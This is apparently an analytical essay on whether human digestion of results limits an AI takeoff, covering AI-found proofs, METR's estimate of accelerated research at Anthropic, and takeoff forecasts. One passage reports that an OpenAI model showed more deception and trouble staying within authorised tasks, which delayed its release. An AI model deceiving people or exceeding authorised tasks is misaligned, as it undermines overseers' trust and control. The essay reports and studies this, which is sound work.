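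The 3SUM problem shows in more detail what people add to an AI result. The task is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes time proportional to n², and for decades nobody improved the exponent. A related problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, seemed stuck at n³. Claude discovered an algorithm that lowers both exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it. Their exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The improvement is far too small to matter in practice, but it refutes two standard assumptions of the field.

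The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers and calculates only the entries that are needed, by skipping the unnecessary steps in a method from 1982. It solves neither problem directly, but theorists had already proved that a fast way to do this kind of multiplication would give faster solutions to 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. They had used these proofs, called reductions, mostly as evidence that the problems were all hard. When one problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions immediately made the rest faster to solve. Integrating the new result took little time because people had spent years organising the field.

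Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended the result to versions of the problem with any odd number of terms.

Something similar happened with the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the hypothesis is false. The web page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as mainly AI-generated and rates human understanding of it as "some parts". A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

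| Result | Announced in 2026 | Machine check | Explanation or simpler proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | 20 July | same day | Tao's explanation a day later |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | early October | reported in the paper | readable paper at once, different 3SUM algorithm after six weeks |
| Exponential time hypothesis | late October | reported with Anthropic's proof | simpler refutation after a month |
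| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | next day | none when the proof came out |

These famous results attracted experts immediately, so they show how fast human digestion can be rather than how fast it usually is. Torres mentions that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the stricter Lean tests on many of them. Tao describes a similar backlog in an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The database has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, and many have no expert willing to vouch for them.

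Even experts who work with the AI from the start need time to rework its arguments. Tao (2026) wrote in September that Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster had spent several weeks putting AI-generated arguments about fluid equations into an acceptable form, and then had to release them earlier than planned. On 20 November, Tao (2026) listed three new results by how "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first, and the Riemann proof came last.

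Some of the stages can run at the same time. When Claude produced a new result about the zeta function in August, Anthropic had two mathematicians study the argument while another employee formalised it with Claude. The delay is then only as long as the slower task.

### Referees

Publication still depends on volunteer reviewers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. In November, the public list for its 2027 meeting showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the volunteers must write about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The list doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI, but the programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

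The committee now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Tao similarly proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

These rules deliberately hold the flow of papers to the pace at which people can understand them. Both authors and reviewers at STOC may use AI, and Weinreich expects companies to offer fully automatic refereeing. That could clear the queue even if no person had understood the papers. The last two of Tao's stages by definition include acceptance by human mathematicians, so they will stay slow for as long as people are slow, but that doesn't settle whether they also slow AI.

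### Does AI need people to digest its results?

One reason to think so, according to Tao, is that AI systems learn mathematics from theory that people have spent centuries putting in order. He calls their training data the output of canonicalisation. Evidence from 2026 supports him on the importance of existing theory. The systems in First Proof did best on problems that resembled published results. Three systems solved one problem by adapting its author's published proof of a closely analogous one. According to Torres, a number theorist said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

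Vassilevska Williams tested how much human groundwork the 3SUM result needed. Years earlier, she had thought of essentially the approach Claude used, and her student had tried it without success on several methods of multiplying tables of numbers. She gave the student's unpublished notes to two publicly available Claude models, along with the 1982 paper and a paper stating some related conjectures. One model refuted the conjectures in 20 minutes and the other in 27. With one more prompt, each found an algorithm that was enough to settle 3SUM and shortest paths. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts.

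The experiment was small, and she already knew which papers to attach. Still, it suggests that a few pages of unfinished human thought can determine whether a system succeeds. A stronger system may not need them, since Anthropic's internal model found the algorithm and presumably never saw the notes. Organised human knowledge substituted for capability here, so the reverse could also be true.

All this evidence concerns theory that people had digested before AI arrived. Human digestion would limit AI's further progress only if it were also necessary for the new results.

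Proof checkers let AI build on new theorems before anyone has understood them. Once a checker such as Lean has accepted a theorem, a later proof can cite it in one line, and no one needs to understand why it is true. Suppose there are five layers of results, and each result uses the one below it ten times. The proof of the top result takes 100,000 basic steps written out in full, but only 50 steps with citations. People get the same benefit from textbooks, but they usually want to understand a theorem before they rely on it.

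The Riemann proof is the clearest case of AI building on results that no person had digested. Nobody can have read 17 million lines in the months the project took, so most of the later steps must rest on earlier ones that only computers had checked. Alpöge guided the work, and Torres notes that it took months of repeated, expert-guided effort, so it doesn't show that AI could have done it alone. But the guidance evidently didn't require a human to understand each intermediate result. The Jacobian counterexample is a weaker case. Weinreich reports that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many of them written with a lot of AI help. People could build on the counterexample because it was easy to check, whether or not they knew where it came from.

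### Correct but hard to reuse

A proof can pass the checker and still be of little use to later work. The article about Tao's June post describes an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had formalised. At one point the proof should have established that two quantities are equal. The theorem needed only a weaker fact, that if the first is zero then so is the second, so the AI proved that instead. The theorem was correct, but anyone who needed the equality elsewhere would have to prove it themselves. The AI had also invented new names for objects already in the library.

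Habits like these would slow machines as well as people. A library full of narrow or duplicate lemmas is harder to search, and a model trained on it would learn a less orderly version of mathematics, so canonicalisation might matter even to an AI that doesn't need textbooks. But AI systems could do this work themselves. One that needs the stronger statement can try to prove it, which may now take hours, and others could merge duplicates and look for more general versions.

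There is little evidence on how well AI can organise its own results. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes Ansatz, a system with a graph-based memory. Its developers tested it on the third First Proof batch, but another language model graded it by comparing its recorded results with the published answers and didn't review the proofs. In a broad survey of the field, Jiang and colleagues list better ways of representing mathematical relationships as a priority for future research. According to the article on Tao's post, written in June, AI still couldn't reorganise a whole library.

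Tao has suggested that machines generate libraries of rough proofs for mathematicians to refine, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. He has also looked for ways to speed up the human part of the work. In October, his *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) invited readers to use AI to explore a new argument in number theory, with the aim of improving human understanding rather than replacing it.

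A deeper objection is that digestion produces new concepts as well as tidier proofs. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) observes that Tao's five stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove, so they don't cover where the ideas come from. To explain why some equations have no solution by ordinary formulas, Évariste Galois introduced a new kind of object, the group, which reorganised the whole subject. Gangloff argues that current AI systems mostly recombine existing building blocks. If so, AI would eventually exhaust what it could do with the concepts people had given it, and would have to wait for people to digest its results into new ones.

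Gangloff calls this account of how the models work a conjecture and dates it to August, three months before the Riemann proof. The proof seriously challenges the conjecture, since mathematicians are already discussing what the proof's new ideas could lead to. But until somebody explains the proof, it will be hard to tell how much of it is new concepts and how much is an enormous combination of old ones.

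So far, mathematics gives good evidence that AI can keep finding proofs even when human understanding falls far behind. The evidence is much weaker on whether AI can keep its own knowledge in order over many generations of results, because almost everything it has proved rests on a few months of its own work and centuries of human work. A gradual loss of order might appear only when new models have to learn mostly from what earlier models wrote, as a version of the paradigm tax.

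Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machine digestion, because a computer can decide for certain whether a proof is correct. No program can determine with that certainty whether a new training method will work in a larger model, and AI-written code can pass its tests but later turn out to be hard to maintain. If digestion were slow even in mathematics, it would probably be slow almost everywhere. But AI's ability to verify its own proofs within days is weaker evidence that digestion will be fast in fields where a wrong answer can go unnoticed for months.

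## Where does the time go as AI takes over work inside AI companies?

People at AI companies still have to test, review and judge much of what their AI systems produce, because no proof checker can certify a new AI model. Anthropic has published more about this work than its competitors have. Its engineers now merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but the best outside estimate is that its models improve only about twice as fast as before.

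### How much faster the tasks have become

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Some individual tasks now take far less time. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

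Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The count depends partly on which code is included. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an earlier estimate from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put Claude's share at about 50% of merged code, but closer to 90% with one-off scripts included. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that engineers merged 67% more pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per day as they adopted Claude Code, a much smaller rise than the later increase in lines of code.

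AI also lets companies do work that would otherwise take too much time to be worth doing. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presumably would never have had an engineer spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of ordinary work.

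Surveys have a similar problem. In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a broader survey by METR (2026), people reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

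People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Newer trials probably underestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers kept some tasks out of its trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed tasks on which AI helps most.

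### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave better evidence on the models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

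METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times.

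The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but the internal models make that much harder to believe.

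METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

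Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Even the researchers who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

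Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. These figures all come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error, such as a benchmark index that exaggerates recent gains.

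The doubled pace in this assessment is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' strong claim that digestion stops progress from accelerating at all, unless the acceleration soon fades. It is compatible with the middle claim that digestion only limits the speed-up, because the limit could be anywhere above a doubling.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if researchers work four times as fast, models don't improve four times as fast, because researchers are only one input. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates how much faster models would improve.

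Suppose Anthropic could choose between keeping its present AI tools and having no AI but staff who did everything X times faster, including meetings, reading and thinking. In this estimate, the labour speed-up is the value of X at which the company would be indifferent. This differs from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, because without AI the staff would have chosen different work. It also differs from having X times as many employees, which would help less.

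Two steps lead from X to progress. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments, and Redwood guesses that

speed-up of algorithmic progress = X^0.55 × C^0.45

where C is the increase in experimental compute. If X is 4 and compute stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. But Redwood attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. The overall speed-up is therefore

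2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

To double the pace of progress, labour has to speed up by a factor of about 5.3. Redwood is unsure of the exponent on labour and also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice of exponent makes a large difference.

| Labour speed-up | Overall progress if the exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.09 times | 1.18 times | 1.24 times |
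| 2.5 times | 1.21 times | 1.44 times | 1.60 times |
| 4 times | 1.34 times | 1.76 times | 2.09 times |
| 10 times | 1.66 times | 2.70 times | 3.67 times |

(The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so there is no ceiling. Redwood trusts it only for increases of less than about 30 times.)

Redwood's own guess for the labour speed-up with Mythos was only about 1.55. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used Anthropic's code output to reach a higher central estimate of about 2.5. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code would make them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. But some of the extra code is padding. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing eight by a middle value of 1.83 gives a real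 increase in code of about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more cautious model would then put the labour speed-up at around two.

Kwa also argues that the rest of a researcher's work can't be a strict bottleneck. Suppose research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers spent half of each day on each. If coding became instantaneous, they could do twice as much of the other work, which would need only twice as much code. But Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much. Either researchers are using the extra code to partly make up for a shortage of other work, or people are writing a lot of code that research doesn't need. Kwa thinks the second explanation is possible, since writing code with AI is fun.

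Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead works backwards from METR's result of a doubled pace and gets a much larger labour speed-up. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, after allowing for progress from larger training runs and uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of that, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements have already been made. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the present figure at about twelve.

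Estimates of the labour speed-up rose from about 1.5x in spring to about 10x in November. Better internal models probably explain some of the increase, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Either the earlier estimates were too low, or something other than AI labour contributed to the acceleration METR found.

### The work that hasn't sped up

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much slow work remains. Suppose AI makes part of the work eight times faster, leaves the rest at its old speed, and raises the overall pace 1.9-fold. Then about 46% of the original work hasn't sped up. A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 53, and about 46 of those are spent on the slow part. Real AI development isn't one fixed project, but the calculation shows how quickly the remaining slow steps come to take up most of the time.

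Some of the time goes to code review. Anthropic says that as Claude wrote more code, review by people became a new bottleneck. This is a form of human digestion, since an engineer has to read a change and decide whether the rest of the system can rely on it. Anthropic has already automated part of this work, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Code review therefore looks like a delay that better AI can shorten.

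Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue, so someone has to decide which ones matter. To test Claude's judgement, the company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had made a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview better 64% of the time.

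Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favours the models. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was good, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. So Claude could already help people avoid detours in spring 2026, but replacing their judgement altogether would probably have made the research worse.

Anthropic replies that most progress in AI doesn't need brilliant judgement. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If people do only the few percent of the work that sets direction, each person can direct far more work. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of the work stayed at human speed, progress could become up to 20 times faster. But the measured speed-up is about twofold, so either setting direction takes a much larger share of the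 time than Anthropic suggests, or it isn't the main limit yet.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so there was still work to do before the method could be used in a real product.

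Compute is the other obvious candidate, since waiting for experiments and training runs may account for much of the time that AI labour can't save. Extra compute may also explain some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. The economist Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more experimental compute for them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR is confident that training compute isn't the explanation, but experimental compute is a separate input and could still explain part of the acceleration.

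Redwood's formula shows why the contributions of labour and experimental compute are hard to separate. If both double, algorithms improve twice as fast. Doubling only labour would make them improve 1.46 times as fast, and doubling only compute 1.37 times. Labour alone therefore accounts for 46% of the increase, compute alone for 37%, and the remaining 17% requires doubling both.

If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, which is the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion. The best-supported explanations for the gap between code and progress are that compute is scarce and that code is a poor measure of progress. Review and judgement are also constraints, but Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is getting better at both.

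### Does the acceleration sustain itself?

Speeding up research once is easier than keeping it fast, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Suppose research input used to double every year, which was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. Keeping them improving twice as fast would require research input to quadruple every year. If new staff and chips still supplied only one doubling, AI would have to supply the other every year. A fixed boost from AI would raise the pace for a while before progress fell back towards its old rate.

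The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks AI's contribution isn't growing nearly fast enough. He accepts that AI already helps improve itself, and he expects extremely fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace, and that much of the help from better AI only offsets the growing difficulty of the work. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

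This argument supports the strong claim, though it depends on diminishing returns in general rather than on digestion alone. Cunningham and colleagues also found the loop too weak, but by their figures it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. A few better models could bring that improvement, while one of five to ten times would be much harder to achieve.

Part of Naam's case depends on the choice of axes. Suppose every tenfold increase in research input adds 10 points to a capability index. Plotted against input, the scores flatten sharply, which looks like diminishing returns. But if 10 extra points also mean that AI can complete tasks ten times as long, task length rises in direct proportion to input, and the same data show no diminishing returns. The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, so we can't infer from the curve's shape how much a better model adds to research.

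The same objection doesn't defeat Naam's estimate of the loop's strength, which is the amount that better algorithms raise capability multiplied by the amount that higher capability raises research effort. Rescaling the index to double the first number halves the second, so the product stays the same. To challenge the estimate, a critic has to show that Naam measured one of the links badly, for instance by using index scores from one range of capability and research gains from another.

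The claim in his September essay that there are no signs of acceleration looks weaker after METR's assessment. He warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same. But a single doubling of the pace doesn't refute him, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still amplify the effect of more chips and staff. The better test is whether the pace keeps rising when those inputs don't grow any faster.

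### Delays that companies choose

Some of the time between models goes to checks that a company could skip. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

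Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily delay research by as much, or at all. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and an unreleased model can write code and run experiments to help develop its successor. To slow the self-improvement loop, a company has to restrict internal use or postpone the next training run.

Safety checks also take up a larger share of the time as everything else speeds up. If a company spends five months building a model and one month testing it, testing takes a sixth of the time. If AI cuts the building to one month, the same tests take half. Skipping them would then double the pace, so the temptation to skip them grows just as the models become more powerful.

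Chosen checks differ from unavoidable ones mainly in whom they delay. If a training run needs at least a week of steps that must run in sequence, every developer has to wait that week, however reckless. A month of safety tests delays only the developers that run them. Such tests can support the weak claim, that digestion delays takeoff, but not the claim that AI can't go faster. They reliably limit the whole industry's pace only if its fastest developers all accept them or a government enforces them.

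Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, published a joint statement backed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. It says society may need an option to "buy time", but that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, though it warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

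## How do forecasts of a fast takeoff account for these delays?

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff know that experiments and training runs take time, but their models include only some of these delays. Which delays they include can change the predicted length of a takeoff from months to years.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the calculation behind it. The paper divides takeoff into three steps and estimates how long human researchers would need for each, with no help from AI and no increase in computing power. It then estimates how many times faster AI would make software progress at the start and end of each step.

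| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a superhuman coder to an AI that can replace the best human AI researcher | 4 years | 5 times, rising to 25 | about 4 months |
| From there to an AI vastly better than people at AI research | 19 years | 25 times, rising to 250 | about 4 months |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times, rising to 2,000 | about 2 months |

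If the speed-up grows from m₁ to m₂ by a constant percentage per unit of progress, a step that would take people T years takes

T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the middle step this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years.

The three times add up to about nine months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole takeoff is about a year. The median total can exceed the sum of the medians when a step has some chance of taking very long. Suppose each of two steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median total is 11 years. AI 2027's steps are even more uncertain, with an 80% interval for the last one that runs from about four days to more than a century.

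Kokotajlo and Lifland account for slow experiments by forecasting a smaller speed-up for software progress than for coding. They suppose that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster, but they expect software progress to become only 5 times faster, because the company would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and choose what to test next.

For AI that also does this thinking, they start with a company whose staff all work 30 times faster. With the same chips, each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. They estimate that this cuts progress per hour of thought to about 22% of its previous level, so the company makes progress about 7 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best one multiplies it by 2.5. The shared blind spots of near-identical copies then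 remove about half the gain. The overall speedup is about 26, which they round to 25, even though the company has 900 times as much labour, of higher quality.

The numbers in this calculation are poorly supported. The 22% comes largely from a poll of six AI safety researchers, who thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow them to 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because frontier research uses more compute, then extrapolated to a thirtyfold cut. A different breakdown of the speed-up gave 417 instead of 26, but they rejected 417 as too high.

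The later speed-ups depend mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that without better taste, limited hardware and slow experiments would bring sharply diminishing returns. They assume that taste could become at least 1,000 times more productive than that of the best humans. They base this on seeing no sign of returns levelling off among top researchers, which is weak evidence for such a large extrapolation.

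The forecast has no separate term for training time. Its final step takes about two months, which is less time than it now takes to pretrain a single frontier model.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced this calculation with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. Takeoff in the new model starts with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. It ends with an AI that, at virtually all intellectual tasks, leads the best human by twice as much as the best human leads a median professional.

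The model treats experimental compute and research taste as separate inputs. Better coding matters less as the company runs short of compute for experiments, so the fastest takeoffs usually require taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Taste doesn't improve that fast with Lifland's median settings. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in AI 2027 each took about 30% less time. Taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of the simulations.

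This median result is close to the strong claim that progress stops accelerating, although the simulated company can still reach superintelligence through growing compute. The model gives a 26% chance of reaching it within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. In the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

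The most important number in the model is how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group estimated this rate from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability in other skills. Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone had studied taste itself, at least publicly. By August 2026, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast taste improves.

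The forecasters have moved their dates for the start of takeoff later and then earlier. The December model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the automated coder more than a year earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. In the model, an earlier start tends to go with a shorter takeoff, though it doesn't by itself cause one.

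In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added training time to the forecasting model (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Until then, a simulated company could benefit from a better algorithm without spending time training an AI model that used it. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. They say they might still be missing other delays of this kind.

Halstead allows for such unknown serial steps by giving each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum between the automated coder and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything. If 20% of the simulations would otherwise finish within six months, this rule lowers the share to 15%. The precaution is sensible, but both the six months and the 25% are guesses.

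The model still assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, and Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would push his dates back a little. The August forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out regulation, voluntary pauses and most other delays from human digestion.

### Counting progress in extra researchers

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their forecast later, when AI can do all AI research. They estimate how much progress would fit into a year without more chips, rather than when superintelligence will arrive. They think there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

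These forecasts use the standard growth model. They estimate the returns to research mostly from past gains in efficiency, then adjust that estimate for influences missing from the historical data. The AI Futures Project objects that they convert every improvement into a number of extra researchers working in parallel. This could make takeoff look too slow, because it leaves out the experiments that better research taste could save, or too fast, because it leaves out the order in which the work has to happen.

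| Forecast | Length of takeoff | How it represents slow steps | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Median of about 1 year from a superhuman coder | Experiments limit the speed-up, and better taste loosens the limit | Separate training time |
| AI Futures Model | Lifland's median was 2 years from an automated coder, before training time was added | Separate terms for experimental compute and taste, and for training since August 2026 | Data shortages, human institutions |
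| Davidson and Houlden | About a 60% chance of 3 years' progress in under 1 year, after full automation | Adjustments to the returns to research | The order in which work has to happen |

None of these forecasts has a separate term for organising new results and integrating them with what AI systems already know. If AI research developed a backlog like the one in mathematics, it would appear in the forecasts only as a general fall in productivity.

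### What the September 2026 review found

Chan and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, independent academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Davidson. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, but they are much less sure about some frictions than others.

The forecasts' most detailed evidence is about diminishing returns. Central estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration, but the 90% intervals for two of the areas extend below 1.

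They use averages from these areas to calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. This calculation ignores limits on compute and data and sets no minimum time per doubling, so the ninth doubling takes only about 15 days. If every doubling took at least a month, the pace would level off after about 15 months at 4.5 times its starting level.

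Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because it is still unclear whether useful experiments need to grow with frontier training runs.

The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress past 2028. Some forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think a shortage of data may hold back biology, where feedback is slow, more than AI research.

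The evidence on tasks that are hard to automate is indirect. A theoretical model by Davidson and other economists shows that automating software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion even if some bottlenecks remain. But there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow everything else.

Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of how much time-intensive processes, such as long training runs, could hold progress back. This friction matters most to the argument about digestion, so their overall conclusion does little to refute that argument. They also accept Trammell's point that growth models may fail for extremely large research workforces. They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much each friction slows them down.

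### How much is left to discover?

A delay in each round of research matters only if many rounds remain. AI 2027 implies that many do, because it assumes steep diminishing returns.

The 19 years in the middle step come from extrapolating a curve, without any list of the discoveries that superintelligence would require. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people would need about 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best, which multiplies the total research by 1.5. They define the next step as twice as large, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to 33.75, an increase of about 19 years. If going from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same method would give 60 years for the next step.

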